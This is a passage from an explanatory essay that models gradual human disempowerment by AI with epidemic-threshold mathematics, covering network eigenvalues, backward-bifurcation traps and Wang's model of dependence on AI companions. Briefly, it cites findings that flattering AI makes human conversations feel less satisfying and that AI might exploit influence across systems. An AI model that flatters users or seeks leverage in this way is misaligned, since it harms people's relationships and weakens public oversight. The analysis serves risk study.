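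The average number of links is nearly equal, but the threshold is five times lower with a hub. At a ratio of 0.2, one unit of loss at the hub causes 20 units elsewhere, and each of those causes 0.2 units at the hub. The hub therefore loses four units after two generations, an average factor of two per generation.

At a ratio of 0.08, one unit of loss at the hub still causes eight units elsewhere, but only 0.64 units come back, and R0 is 0.8. The loss fades, but by the formula for loop gain, a unit that starts at the hub leads to 25 units in total, compared with three for a unit that starts anywhere else.

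The hub could be an AI supplier whose model a hundred public agencies use to draft their decisions. If people lose influence over the supplier, it can change the model in ways that weaken their influence over every agency. The return path, from an agency to the supplier, is less obvious. If an agency lets its caseworkers go because the model does their job, it can no longer threaten to drop the supplier, so the public has one fewer way to put pressure on the supplier. A social media platform that many news organisations depend on for readers might have the same kind of return path.

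Without the return path, the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is zero, and the harm to the agencies fades however large it is. With a return path, λ₁ is the square root of 100ab, where a is the strength of each link from the supplier to an agency and b is the strength of each link back. If the return path is weak, with a at 1 and b at 0.01, λ₁ is 1, half that of the ring. The number of institutions that depend on one supplier is therefore a poor guide to the threshold unless one also knows how much the supplier depends on them.

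Differences in repair rates between institutions also affect R0, and the hub's rate has the largest effect. If institution j repairs losses at rate δⱼ, the entries of K are βAᵢⱼ/δⱼ. Suppose the hub network has an R0 of 0.8 and losses last five years at every institution. If losses at the hub last 20 years instead, R0 rises to 1.6. If losses at one of the other institutions last 20 years instead, R0 rises only to 0.81.

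In many real networks, a few members have very many links and the large majority have few, according to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014). One member with two-way links to 10,000 others makes λ₁ at least 100, however sparse the rest of the network is, so the threshold is at most 0.01. Prakash and colleagues use this effect to explain why the threshold approaches zero as such networks grow.

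### Losses that are all or nothing

The equation suits an institution where people lose leverage by degrees. Some losses, like infections, are all or nothing. For example, an agency may either keep its human appeals panel or abolish it. In that case xᵢ is a probability, and the equation is approximate because it treats neighbours as independent of one another. An exact description of 101 such agencies has to track 2¹⁰¹ combinations of states, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

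Neighbours' states are correlated. An agency that has just abolished its panel probably did so under the influence of a neighbour, and that neighbour has no panel left to abolish. The equation therefore counts some spread that cannot happen. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, measured the error on random networks in which every member has three links. The eigenvalue rule puts the threshold at 0.333, but in their simulations it was about 0.545. Treating pairs of neighbours exactly raises the estimate to 0.5. They came closer by also recording how long ago each member recovered, since one that recovered recently probably still has infected neighbours. But they note that nobody has an exact solution even for a network whose members form a line.

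*Decay towards the overall-healthy state in SIS epidemics on networks* (2013) reports that the true threshold is at or above 1/λ₁ for any network with two-way links. Losses on such a network therefore fade if R0 is below one, but they may also fade if it is above one. For example, the random networks of Cantwell and Moore could have a calculated R0 of 1.5 and still lose the infection quickly.

The 2013 paper also cites a limit on how long the fading takes. If N is the number of members, the average time until every loss has healed is at most

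(log N + 1)/(δ − βλ₁)

With losses that last five years and a β/δ of 0.08, the upper limit is about 33 years for the ring and 140 for the hub network. The actual times may be much shorter, but a society just below the threshold has no guarantee of recovery within a human lifetime.

Above the threshold, if the number of members is finite, all of them will eventually recover at once by chance, and the loss won't return unless something outside restarts it. The lasting level in the equation is therefore not permanent in the random process. *Approximating quasi-stationary behaviour in network-based SIS dynamics* (Overton, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) describes the behaviour that takes its place as approximately stable.

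How reassuring this is depends on the number of members. Suppose every member affects every other, R0 is 2 and one member starts with a loss. The standard formula for such a process gives these average times until no loss remains.

| Members | Average lifetimes of a loss | Years, if each loss lasts five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 20 | 47 | 234 |
| 50 | More than 9,000 | More than 45,000 |

With five ministries, luck may well end the process within a generation. With fifty, the difference between "permanent" and "quasi-stationary" has no practical meaning.

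How long loss persists around a hub also depends on whether the effects of its dependants add up. *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks* (2018) compares two rules. Under the usual rule, every infected neighbour adds to the hub's risk of reinfection, and the epidemic's lifespan grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. Under the other, the risk is the same whether one neighbour is infected or a hundred, and the lifespan grows only logarithmically. In the case of the AI supplier, each agency that can no longer leave may further weaken the public's bargaining position with the supplier, or the first few departures of skilled staff may cause nearly all the damage. The low threshold in the table assumes that the effects add up.

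### Losses that happen only once

The model also assumes that people can lose the same leverage again after winning it back. This may be wrong if they learn from the first loss and, for instance, write the restored right into the constitution. For diseases that give lasting immunity, epidemiologists instead use the susceptible–infected–removed (SIR) model, where the eigenvalue rule can fail badly.

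Draief and colleagues analyse a simple model in which an infected member has one chance to infect each neighbour, with probability β, and can never be infected again. On a ring, λ₁ is 2, so the rule puts the threshold at a β of 0.5. But only the first case has two uninfected neighbours. Every later case was infected by one neighbour and can infect only the other, so it causes β further cases on average, which is less than one. At a β of 0.8, the rule gives an R0 of 1.6, yet the average outbreak is about nine cases, whether the ring has 101 members or a million.

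The hub network has no sharp threshold in this model either. An infection that starts at the hub reaches 100β of the others on average and then stops. That average is 5 at a β of 0.05, 10 at 0.1 and 20 at 0.2, with no jump at 0.1.

Prakash and colleagues give the same tipping point for diseases with lifelong immunity as for those without it. Their theorem shows only that the infection-free state is stable below that point, which is compatible with the ring. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that the two kinds of disease can behave differently on the same network, and conjectures that the difference depends on whether the infection has a steady state. A network can therefore support a lasting cycle of losing and recovering leverage if repair only restores the old position, but only a passing wave of loss if repair also prevents a repeat.

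### Losses that stay in one place

Loss can sustain itself in one part of a network while barely affecting the rest. If one institution in a ring of a million also has a hundred clients of its own, this hub makes λ₁ slightly greater than 10. With β/δ at 0.2, the whole network has an R0 of about 2, whereas the ring without the hub's clients would have an R0 of 0.4. The loss persists around the hub, but each step away along the ring reduces it by about four-fifths, so nearly all of the million institutions are almost unaffected.

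*Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) distinguishes an infection that survives around a hub from one that spreads from the hub to the whole population. *Delocalized Epidemics on Graphs* (2016) also notes that a long-lived infection isn't always an epidemic. Someone who calculated an R0 of 2 for a country's institutions would also need to check the eigenvector, which shows where a small loss concentrates as it grows. If nearly all of the loss falls on one supplier and its clients, it is misleading to say that society is above the threshold.

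Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, approach the same problem by giving each community its own threshold. They cut the links between communities and calculate 1/λ₁ for each one. They assume the same spread and recovery rates throughout, so the thresholds differ only because the communities have different shapes. A community's threshold cannot be lower than the whole network's, because restoring the links cannot lower λ₁.

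One of their examples is a network of contacts between residents of the English town of Haslemere, recorded with wearable sensors. The whole network has a threshold of about 0.16, and its eight communities have thresholds from 0.20 to 0.39. With β/δ at 0.15, the infection died out everywhere. At 0.296, above the thresholds of six communities but below those of the other two, the infection persisted in all eight.

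They didn't test a value such as 0.18, which would be the most interesting for human leverage. At that level, no community could sustain an infection alone, but the network as a whole could, just as the three domains in the earlier example exceeded the threshold only when combined.

Two features of the study limit how well it applies to real outbreaks. Hoang and Nguyen simulated approximate equations for infection probabilities, so their results could not reveal errors in the approximation. They also removed links from the best-connected residents, reducing the largest number of contacts from 37 to 8. Removing links can only raise the threshold, so the original town was at least as vulnerable as their version. When an outbreak starts in one community, the level of infection elsewhere can be tiny, as in the million-member ring, although Hoang and Nguyen conclude that the outbreak will inevitably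 spread to the entire network.

### When opinions change the number

So far β has been fixed, but people hand work over to a machine more readily if they think well of it, and they may think better of it once they see others using it. *Modeling and Control of Sustainable Transitions through Opinion-Behavior Coupling in Heterogeneous Networks* (Alutto, Bellotti and colleagues, 2025) includes this feedback in a model of electric-car adoption. Each community contains people who have not adopted an electric car, people who have, and people who gave it up dissatisfied and may later reconsider. The model multiplies each community's adoption rate by its opinion of electric cars, a number between 0 and 1. That opinion is a weighted average of the community's original view, the views of similar communities and the amount of adoption it can see.

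The result is an "opinion-dependent reproduction number", which changes as opinions do. For a single community with opinion x it reduces to

1 − δ + βx

This is a growth factor per time step, not a count of further adoptions per adopter. For Society B from the one-domain model, with β = 0.25, δ = 0.2 and x = 1, the formula gives 1.05, whereas R0 is 1.25. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, but their sizes aren't comparable.

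Because opinions change, Alutto and colleagues also calculate the reproduction number at the highest and lowest opinions the model allows. In an invented example, a community gives a weight of 0.5 to its original opinion of 0.6, 0.2 to current views and 0.3 to the adoption it sees. Its opinion then stays between 0.3 and 0.8, and settles at 0.375 if nobody adopts. With a δ of 0.12, their theorem implies the following.

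| Adoption rate, β | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Adoption dies out from any starting level |
| 0.15 to 0.32 | A small amount of adoption dies out |
| Above 0.32 | The state without adoption is unstable, and at least one lasting level exists |

The first boundary uses the highest opinion, and the second uses the opinion that people settle on without any adoption. Using the lowest opinion would give a boundary of 0.4. Above 0.4, the state without adoption is unstable even under the most pessimistic assumption about opinions, so this boundary is a safe test when only the original opinions are known.

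For electric cars, lasting adoption is the goal. If the adopted behaviour is instead letting an AI system make decisions that people used to make, a maximal reproduction number below one is reassuring, because no change in public enthusiasm can then make the behaviour self-sustaining.

A reproduction number above one guarantees that adoption persists at some level, but that level can be far below the present one. In a simulation based on German survey data, 19.4% of people began as adopters, the share whose households had an electric or plug-in hybrid car. The reproduction number settled at 1.32, but adoption fell to about 6% as average opinion dropped from 0.54 to 0.37. Alutto and colleagues chose the adoption rate to produce a plausible course of events and drew the weights on opinion at random, so 1.32 is not a measurement of the German car market.

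In a companion paper, *Predictive Control Strategies for Sustaining Innovation Adoption on Multilayer Social Networks*, Alutto, Xu and colleagues (2025) allow every rate to differ between communities and let people become dissatisfied without ever adopting. They narrow the range of opinions by calculating where opinions would settle if nobody adopted and if everybody did. In the invented example, this lowers the upper limit from 0.8 to 0.75. If the reproduction number is below one at the upper limit, adoption dies out from any starting point. If it is above one at the lower limit, there is at least one lasting level of adoption. Under a further condition on the rates, they prove that there is only one such level and that any starting point with some adoption leads to it. They leave both questions open for cases where that condition doesn't hold.

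Neither paper settles what happens when the reproduction number is below one at the lower limit and above one at the upper limit. A small amount of adoption then dies out because opinion is too unfavourable to support it. A large amount would improve opinion and so raise the reproduction number, perhaps by enough for adoption to sustain itself.

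## Can loss persist when the reproduction number is below one?

A large loss of leverage can sustain itself in a society that would recover from a small one. This can happen if people who have lost leverage also become worse at winning it back. R0 does not reveal this danger because it is calculated for a society where leverage is otherwise intact.

### Losses that weaken repair

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes feedback loops in which a threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it. In one example, a criminal organisation takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, which leaves fewer people able to stop it. Another example is HIV, which destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

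They divide the capacity to respond into reasoning capacity (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation capacity (doing it) and, for groups, coordination capacity (acting together). Human leverage could suffer through a loss of any of the three. An agency that uses an AI system to audit its own decisions may not notice that people have lost influence over them. If it notices only after its caseworkers have left, it will have nobody to take the work back. Employees who once shared an office may find it harder to organise a strike when each works alone with AI assistants.

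In the model of contagious loss, all of these lower the decay rate δ. If repair needs all three capacities and its speed is proportional to each, reducing each by a fifth cuts the rate of repair almost in half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt think that most spirals damage these capacities broadly, so a society weakened by one threat also copes badly with the next. An economic loss could then also make political and cultural losses decay more slowly. They also argue that the point of no return usually comes well before total loss. For example, a company may still be trading after losing too many key employees to keep a healthy culture. They support this with examples rather than measurements, and say they have no tight argument for their wider claim that most existential risks work this way.

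### A small model with a trap

A small change to the one-domain model produces a point of no return. The equation becomes

dx/dt = β(1 + 3x)x(1 − x) − δx

The new factor, 1 + 3x, makes loss spread faster as it accumulates. When people have lost half their leverage, each unit of loss spreads 2.5 times as fast as it would in an intact society. The 3 is an invented number. R0 is still β/δ because the factor is 1 when x is zero.

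Strictly, this equation describes faster spread, not weaker repair. To model weaker repair, one could instead divide δ by 1 + 3x, so that losses last 2.5 times as long when half of leverage is gone. Spread and repair would still balance at the same values of x, so the lasting levels of loss would be the same and only the speed of change would differ.

The effective reproduction number is now R0(1 + 3x)(1 − x). As losses increase, it rises at first, whereas in the original model it could only fall. If R0 is 0.8, it rises above one.

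| Leverage already lost | Effective number | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | A small loss heals |
| 10% | 0.94 | The loss heals |
| 1/6 | 1.00 | The loss stays level, but any disturbance moves it up or down |
| 1/3 | 1.07 | The loss grows |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | The loss stays level, and returns to this level after a disturbance |
| 70% | 0.74 | The loss shrinks towards one half |

A loss below the tipping point of one sixth therefore heals, and a larger one settles at one half. This level is a trap, meaning a stable state of high loss that persists even though a small loss would heal.

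Society A from the one-domain model (β = 0.16, δ = 0.20) has an R0 of 0.8. The new factor changes how Society A recovers from a single shock as follows.

| Leverage lost in the shock | Original model | With the factor 1 + 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | People regain half of it in 13 years | People regain half of it in 37 years |
| 15% | People regain half of it in 12 years | People regain half of it in 79 years |
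| 20% | People regain half of it in 11 years | The loss doubles in 69 years |

A researcher who estimated R0 from very small shocks would get 0.8 in both columns. The next-generation matrix would not distinguish the two cases either, because it also applies only to small losses. Slower recovery from larger shocks would be a warning, but it could be observed only if the society had already suffered some fairly large shocks.

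### Getting in and getting out

Because of the trap, present rates alone are not enough to predict such a society's future. Suppose an outside pressure takes away half a percentage point of Society A's leverage every year, starting from none lost. The total loss passes one sixth after about 41 years. If the pressure stops after 35 years, people eventually recover everything, but if it stops after 45, the loss keeps growing towards one half. R0 is the same in both cases.

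The tipping point and the trap both move when R0 changes.

| R0 | Tipping point | Lasting loss in the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | None | None |
| 0.75 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 6% | 61% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 67% |

If R0 rises slowly from 0.7 in a society that suffers only tiny shocks, people lose little leverage until R0 passes one, and then they lose two-thirds of it. If R0 later falls back to 0.9, 61% of their leverage is still missing, even though it was safe at that value on the way up. The trap merges with the tipping point at an R0 of 0.75 and disappears below that value. *Backward bifurcation underlies rich dynamics in simple disease models* (2015) makes the equivalent point about disease control, that getting R0 below one may not eliminate an infection that is already widespread.

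Lowering R0 can reduce the lasting loss only modestly until R0 is low enough to eliminate it. Reducing R0 from 0.80 to 0.76 lowers the loss from 50% to 41%, but a further reduction to 0.74 eventually removes it. Recovery at 0.74 is very slow because spread and repair almost balance when a third of leverage is missing. With δ at 0.2, the loss takes about 230 years to fall from 50% to 10%, compared with 35 years if R0 is 0.6.

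People can also leave the trap without changing R0 by winning back enough leverage at once to bring the loss below the tipping point. At an R0 of 0.8, they would have to win back a third of all leverage at once, after which the rest would return by itself.

### How strong must the feedback be?

Epidemiologists call this situation a backward bifurcation. On a plot of the lasting level of infection against R0, the curve normally starts at R0 = 1 and runs towards higher values of R0. In a backward bifurcation, it starts at the same point but runs towards lower values, then usually turns back towards higher ones. The stretch before the turn consists of tipping points, and the stretch after it is the trap.

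Weaker repair does not always produce a trap. If the factor in the small model is 1 + ax, a trap can exist when R0 is below one only if a is greater than 1. Otherwise the shrinking stock of leverage, represented by 1 − x, slows the spread at least as much as the feedback speeds it up. When a is 2, the trap exists once R0 reaches 0.89, and when a is 9, once it reaches 0.36. In the version where losses weaken repair, an a of 1 means that repair is a third slower once half of leverage is gone. A society could therefore be in a disempowerment spiral, as Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt define it, without having a trap.

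The small model has the same form as an equation that *Simplicial models of social contagion* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2018) derives for the spread of habits and opinions. In that paper's model, a person can adopt a behaviour from one friend, or from two friends in the same group who have both adopted it. Multiplying out β(1 + 3x)x gives βx + 3βx², where the x² term represents two losses acting together. For example, a ministry might keep its human appeals panel while either the courts or the press could still challenge its abolition, and drop the panel once both have lost their influence.

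Iacopini and colleagues measure the strength of each route relative to recovery, so the one-friend strength serves as R0. They prove that a trap requires a group strength above 1. With a group strength of 2.5 and a one-friend strength of 0.75, their formula gives a tipping point of 20% and a trap at 50%. They also simulated a population of 2,000 at the same group strength. At some one-friend strength below the ordinary threshold, a behaviour that began with 1% of people died out, while one that began with 40% persisted.

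They repeated the exercise on networks built from records of face-to-face contact at a workplace, a conference, a hospital and a high school. In all four, a trap appeared when the group strength was 2 but not when it was 0.8. The spread was simulated, so the result doesn't show whether groups influence people that strongly in practice. *Contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, a 2024 review, reports related findings for other models of group influence, including some with more than two stable states.

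Infectious diseases offer a closer parallel to weakened repair. *Qualitative Analysis and Optimal Control Strategy of an SIR Model* (2018) studies a disease with limited treatment capacity, so a large outbreak leaves a greater share of patients untreated. When R0 is below one, the model can have two lasting levels of infection, and the higher one is stable under a condition on the model's rates. This pattern, called backward bifurcation, can also result from imperfect vaccines or deaths from the disease, according to *Backward Bifurcation and Control in Transmission Dynamics of Arboviral Diseases* (2015).

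A backward bifurcation does not by itself prove that a trap exists. Nangue and Rendall (2025), in *Backward bifurcations and multistationarity*, point out that the standard theorem, by van den Driessche and Watmough, covers only the part of the curve close to R0 = 1, which consists of tipping points. Simulations often show the curve turning round and becoming stable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Nangue and Rendall give an additional criterion that does, and use it to prove that a trap exists in a model of hepatitis C inside the body.

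In the model in *Backward bifurcation of a disease-severity-structured epidemic model with treatment* (2021), a stable state of high infection can exist below R0 = 1 even when the curve of equilibria leaves R0 = 1 in the ordinary forward direction. A modeller therefore has to calculate the high-loss states directly, because behaviour near the threshold isn't enough to determine whether they exist below it.

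### A trap in reliance on AI

In the 2026 preprint *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, Weinan Wang makes that calculation for people who turn to AI for advice and emotional support. (A different Wang worked on the 2003 network threshold.) The model covers personal support, not economic or political leverage, and Wang chose its parameters for illustration instead of estimating them from data.

The population has three groups. A share e uses AI casually, a share a depends on it, and the remaining share h relies mainly on other people. A fourth variable, which Wang calls relational capital, measures how far people can find human support that they trust and find satisfying. It runs from 0 to 1. Wang's symbol for it is R, but C is safer next to so many reproduction numbers. The equations are

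de/dt = Λ(e + a)h − (κ + δ)e

da/dt = κe − Γa

dC/dt = ρh(1 − C) − σ(a + θe)C

In the first equation, existing users draw others into casual use at rate Λ. Casual users become dependent at rate κ or go back to human support at rate δ, which covers less than the decay rate in the earlier models. Dependent users return at rate Γ. In the third equation, people who rely on each other rebuild relational capital at rate ρ, and AI users erode it at rate σ. The number θ, between 0 and 1, reduces the erosion casual users cause.

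The feedback comes from two further formulas:

Λ = β₀ + β₁(1 − C)

Γ = γ₀ + γ₁C

When human ties weaken, C falls, so people take up AI faster and leave dependence more slowly. The model therefore includes both the faster spread used in the small model and the slower repair given there as an alternative.

Wang cites Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) as evidence that AI use erodes human ties. They report that flattering AI makes later conversations with people feel more effortful and less satisfying. Wang also cites a four-week randomised study by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in which people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. Since they chose how much to use it, the loneliness could have come first. A survey by Liu, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found that companion chatbots made some users more confident socially and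 put others at greater risk of isolation. The model cannot represent the users who became more confident, because it assumes that dependence always erodes relational capital and that casual use can at best leave it unchanged.

### Time spent recruiting others

Wang's equivalent of R0 is the invasion number, the average number of new users whom one user recruits when human ties are intact and almost nobody else uses AI:

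β₀ × [1/(κ + δ) + κ/(κ + δ) × 1/(γ₀ + γ₁)]

The brackets contain the average time a user spends recruiting others. A new user is casual for an average of 1/(κ + δ). The user then becomes dependent with probability κ/(κ + δ) and, if so, stays dependent for an average of 1/(γ₀ + γ₁). Multiplying the total time by the recruitment rate β₀ gives the average number of recruits per user.

The same calculation works with relational capital fixed at any other level. The table compares the two extremes, using Wang's illustrative parameters. The preprint doesn't specify a unit of time.

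| | Human ties intact (C = 1) | Human ties gone (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits per user per unit of time | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Average time in casual use | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Share who become dependent | 69% | 69% |
| Average time in dependence | 2 | 20 |
| Average time spent recruiting | 3.4 | 15.9 |
| Invasion number | 0.85 | 13.4 |

Most of the increase comes from people staying dependent ten times as long. The reproduction number becomes dangerous well before it reaches 13.4. By Wang's formula, it passes one when relational capital has fallen by only 6%. If few people use AI at that point, human ties recover and the number falls below one again, but if many do, their use keeps relational capital low and the number stays high.

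### Wang's criterion for a backward bifurcation

Whether this feedback is strong enough depends on the sign of

B = (σ/ρ)(θΓ₁ + κ)(β₁n² + γ₁κK) − KΓ₁n²

where K = κ + δ, Γ₁ = γ₀ + γ₁ and n = Γ₁ + κ. The bifurcation is backward if B is positive.

The part before the minus sign measures the feedback. It is the damage that AI users do to relational capital, relative to the speed of rebuilding, multiplied by the effect of that damage on recruitment (through β₁) and on the length of dependence (through γ₁). The part after the minus sign measures the opposing effect of running out of people to recruit. The condition a > 1 in the small model compares the same two effects.

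With Wang's parameters, the feedback is 0.285 and the opposing effect is 0.168, so B is positive (about 0.118). But this result depends on parameter values that nobody has measured. If AI users eroded relational capital half as fast, the feedback would be 0.143 and B would be negative. With that one change, solving Wang's equations no longer gives a trap at an invasion number of 0.85.

B describes only what happens near the threshold, so Wang also solves for the other equilibria numerically and checks their stability. There are two besides the state without AI.

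| | No AI use | Tipping state | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 0 | 12% | 26% |
| Dependent users | 0 | 9% | 48% |
| People relying mainly on others | 100% | 78% | 25% |
| Relational capital | 1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

In the trap, the invasion number at the prevailing level of relational capital is 3.9. Only a quarter of people remain to be recruited, so each user recruits one other person on average and the level of use stays constant.

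Three quantities change at once, so no single percentage of users separates recovery from the trap the way one-sixth does in the small model. The same number of new users could be harmless if human ties are strong but tip the population into the trap if those ties are already weak.

When Wang varies β₀ and keeps the other parameters fixed, the trap first appears at an invasion number of about 0.69, well before a small amount of AI use could spread by itself. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models skills that people lose by relying on AI, and in that model too, a dependent state exists alongside an autonomous one.

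### Thirty connected groups

In the network version, each node is a group, such as a classroom, a workplace or an online community, with its own users and relational capital. AI users in one group also draw people in neighbouring groups into casual use, with strength η. The invasion number for the network has β₀ + ηλ₁ in place of β₀, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the network, as in the general threshold.

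Wang's example has 30 groups in two communities of 15. Each group is linked to every other group in its community, and three weak links join the communities. Wang scales the links so that λ₁ is 1. Without exposure between groups (η = 0), the invasion number is 0.85, and a small amount of AI use in one group fades. When η is 0.08, the invasion number is 1.13, and AI use spreads from that group until dependence is high in all 30. The change from fading to spreading occurs at an η of about 0.044.

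The loss of human ties accounts for much of the final level of AI use. If relational capital stayed at 1, an invasion number of 1.13 would lead to lasting AI use by about 11% of people. In a single isolated group caught in the trap, the share is already 75%.

The example is less informative about the shape of networks. Exposure from other groups adds to contact within a group, so the connected population has more contact than the isolated one. Nearly all groups have almost the same total strength of links. As Wang notes, groups with equal exposure that change in step behave like one well-mixed population with a higher rate of recruitment. Raising β₀ from 0.2465 to 0.3265 in the model without a network would therefore have nearly the same effect as connecting the groups.

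### Guaranteed recovery

Wang also looks for conditions under which everyone returns to human support from any starting point. One sufficient condition, the fourth separate threshold, is that the invasion number stays below one even when human ties are gone. AI use then declines at every level of relational capital, and human ties recover once few users are left.

| Threshold | Question it answers | Condition | Wang's example |
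|---|---|---|---|
| Local invasion | Can a little AI use grow where human ties are intact? | Invasion number above 1 | 0.85, so no |
| Backward bifurcation | Do other equilibria appear just below that threshold? | B above 0 | 0.118, so yes |
| Network invasion | Can a little AI use grow once groups are connected? | Network invasion number above 1 | 1.13, so yes |
| Guaranteed recovery | Does AI use die out from any starting point? | Invasion number with human ties gone below 1 | 13.4, so no guarantee |

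For connected groups, loss is guaranteed not to persist only if the network invasion number, calculated with no human ties left in any group, is below one. In the example it is 14.7, so the guarantee does not apply.

A population can fail the test for guaranteed recovery and still have no trap. The test assumes the fastest possible recruitment and the longest possible dependence at all times, but recruitment slows and dependence shortens as soon as human ties start to recover. In the small model, the equivalent test would use the largest possible value of 1 + 3x, which is 4, and so would require an R0 below 0.25, even though the trap is gone at any R0 below 0.75. The gap is even wider in Wang's example. When β₀ is just low enough to remove the trap, the invasion number with human ties gone is still about 12.7.

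## How can self-sustaining loss be told from loss driven from outside?

People can keep losing leverage in a society where R0 is well below one, as long as an outside pressure such as the falling cost of AI labour lasts. A long decline is therefore weak evidence that it would continue without outside pressure.

### A constant push

For small losses in a single domain, outside pressure adds a constant b to the model:

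dx/dt = (β − δ)x + b

Here b is the share of leverage that people would lose each year if earlier losses caused no further ones. If R0 is below one, the loss levels off at

x = (b/δ) × 1/(1 − R0)

The first part, b/δ, is the level of loss without feedback, which is one year's outside loss times the number of years a loss lasts. The second part is the multiplier from the formula for loop gain. If R0 is below one, people eventually win everything back once the outside pressure stops. If R0 is above one, the equation has no stable level, and the loss keeps growing after the pressure stops.

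In the three-domain example, couplings of 0.7 between domains give an R0 of 1.1. Reducing them to 0.5 gives an R0 of 0.9, so each unit of outside loss becomes ten units in total. Suppose that losses last ten years on average in both cases, and that a small outside pressure begins and stays constant. The table shows how much leverage is missing, as a multiple of what the pressure removes in one year.

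| Years of pressure | No feedback | R0 = 0.9 | R0 = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 9 | 18 | 22 |
| 50 | 10 | 39 | 65 |
| Long run | 10 | 100 | Grows until little leverage is left to lose |

After 20 years, feedback is fairly easy to detect, but it is hard to tell whether R0 is above or below 1. A society with an R0 of 0.9 and 22% more outside pressure would have lost the same amount by then as the society with an R0 of 1.1.

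If the outside pressure stops, the loss takes 69 years to halve when R0 is 0.9 and 69 years to double when R0 is 1.1. Over the first two decades, it falls by 18% in the first case and grows by 22% in the second. Ordinary economic fluctuations could hide a difference of that size. Also, nobody can run the test unless AI stops getting cheaper.

### Incentives and influence

The general incentives in the gradual disempowerment thesis mostly belong in b, the outside pressure, while influence between systems belongs in the couplings, which alone determine R0. But the same behaviour can belong in either. Kulveit and colleagues mention that AI companies oppose some regulation to protect their future profits. A company can do this before AI has replaced any workers, and at that stage it is an outside pressure. If the company later pays its lobbyists with the wages it saves by replacing workers, each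 lost job adds to the lobbying, and this is a coupling from the economy to politics. Lobbying expenses alone would not distinguish the two, because we would also need to know whether companies that replaced more workers lobbied more because of it.

Progress in AI may also strengthen the couplings between systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect stronger incentives to use influence in one system to gain influence in another, and suggest that AI might be better than people at finding opportunities to do this. If they are right, a society's R0 is not fixed, because the same AI progress that puts the society under pressure also raises R0.

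A rise of this kind would be hard to notice at first. Suppose the couplings between domains in the example rise by 0.01 a year, from 0.5 to 0.7, with no outside pressure. R0 passes one in year 10. An existing loss shrinks by about 5% in total until then, starts to grow, and returns to its original size only in year 20, when R0 is already 1.1. *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* is about a similar lag in epidemiology, called bifurcation delay, between R0 passing one and a major outbreak.

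### Growth rates and lifetimes

If there is no outside pressure, a small loss in one domain grows at the rate δ(R0 − 1). Rearranging this gives

R0 = 1 + growth rate × average lifetime of a loss

Losses that grow by 2% a year imply an R0 of 1.2 if each loss lasts ten years and 1.04 if each lasts two. Both values are above one, but ending the growth would require a 17% cut in the rate of spread in the first case and only a 4% cut in the second.

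This formula treats every loss as equally likely to cause another at any moment until somebody repairs it, but real losses may take time to have any effect. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) gives a general rule for infections that uses the generation interval, which is the time between one person's infection and the infection of somebody they infect.

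If infections grow at rate r, there were fewer cases a years ago than there are now, by a factor of e^(−ra). Today's new cases come from those smaller past groups, so each past case must have caused more than one new case to keep up the growth. If g(a) is the distribution of generation intervals, the exact relationship is

1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da

If the intervals are exponentially distributed, as the one-domain model implies, the rule reduces to R = 1 + rT, where T is the mean interval. If every interval is exactly T, it becomes R = e^(rT), which Wallinga and Lipsitch prove is the highest value for any distribution with that mean. The choice of distribution can change R substantially. For hepatitis C, with growth of 9.6% a year and a mean interval of about 20 years, the first formula gives 2.9 and the second gives 6.8.

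If loss of leverage grows by 2% a year and the mean interval is ten years, the reproduction number is 1.20 or 1.22, depending on the shape of the interval's distribution. The shape therefore hardly matters. The mean matters more, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose a firm stops training juniors. It takes ten years on average for the shortage of experienced staff to weaken anyone's bargaining position elsewhere, and another ten for people to repair the damage. Wallinga and Lipsitch's formula for infections with a latent stage then gives 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. An analyst who counted only the ten years in which the loss has effects would get 1.2.

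The calculation is more complicated when there are several domains. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* derives the equivalent rule for a population made up of groups, which depends on who mixes with whom and on each group's generation intervals. In the example with an R0 of 1.10, if cultural losses last 20 years, economic and political losses last five, and the couplings stay the same, losses grow by about 1.04% a year. Someone who used the economy's five-year lifetime for the whole society would calculate an R0 of 1.05 instead of 1.10.

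All of these rules assume that every new loss comes from an earlier one. If cheaper AI makes the outside pressure grow by 2% a year, losses eventually grow by 2% a year too, whether R0 is 0, 0.5 or 0.9. With ten-year lifetimes, the formula would give an R0 of 1.2 in all three cases.

### Tracing losses to their source

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases that people catch from animals. *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus* (Cauchemez, Fraser and colleagues, 2014) analysed the first 111 confirmed or probable human cases of MERS and found that the number of new clusters was doubling about every 90 days. This growth could have come from the virus sustaining itself in humans, or from an epidemic growing in an animal such as the camel and infecting more and more people.

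Fitting a model with both routes of infection did not distinguish between the two explanations. R values of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.06 were all consistent with the timing of the clusters. If R were 0.3, about 30% of human cases would have come from other humans, and if it were above one, nearly all would have. Estimates of R without infection control ranged from 0.8 to 1.3.

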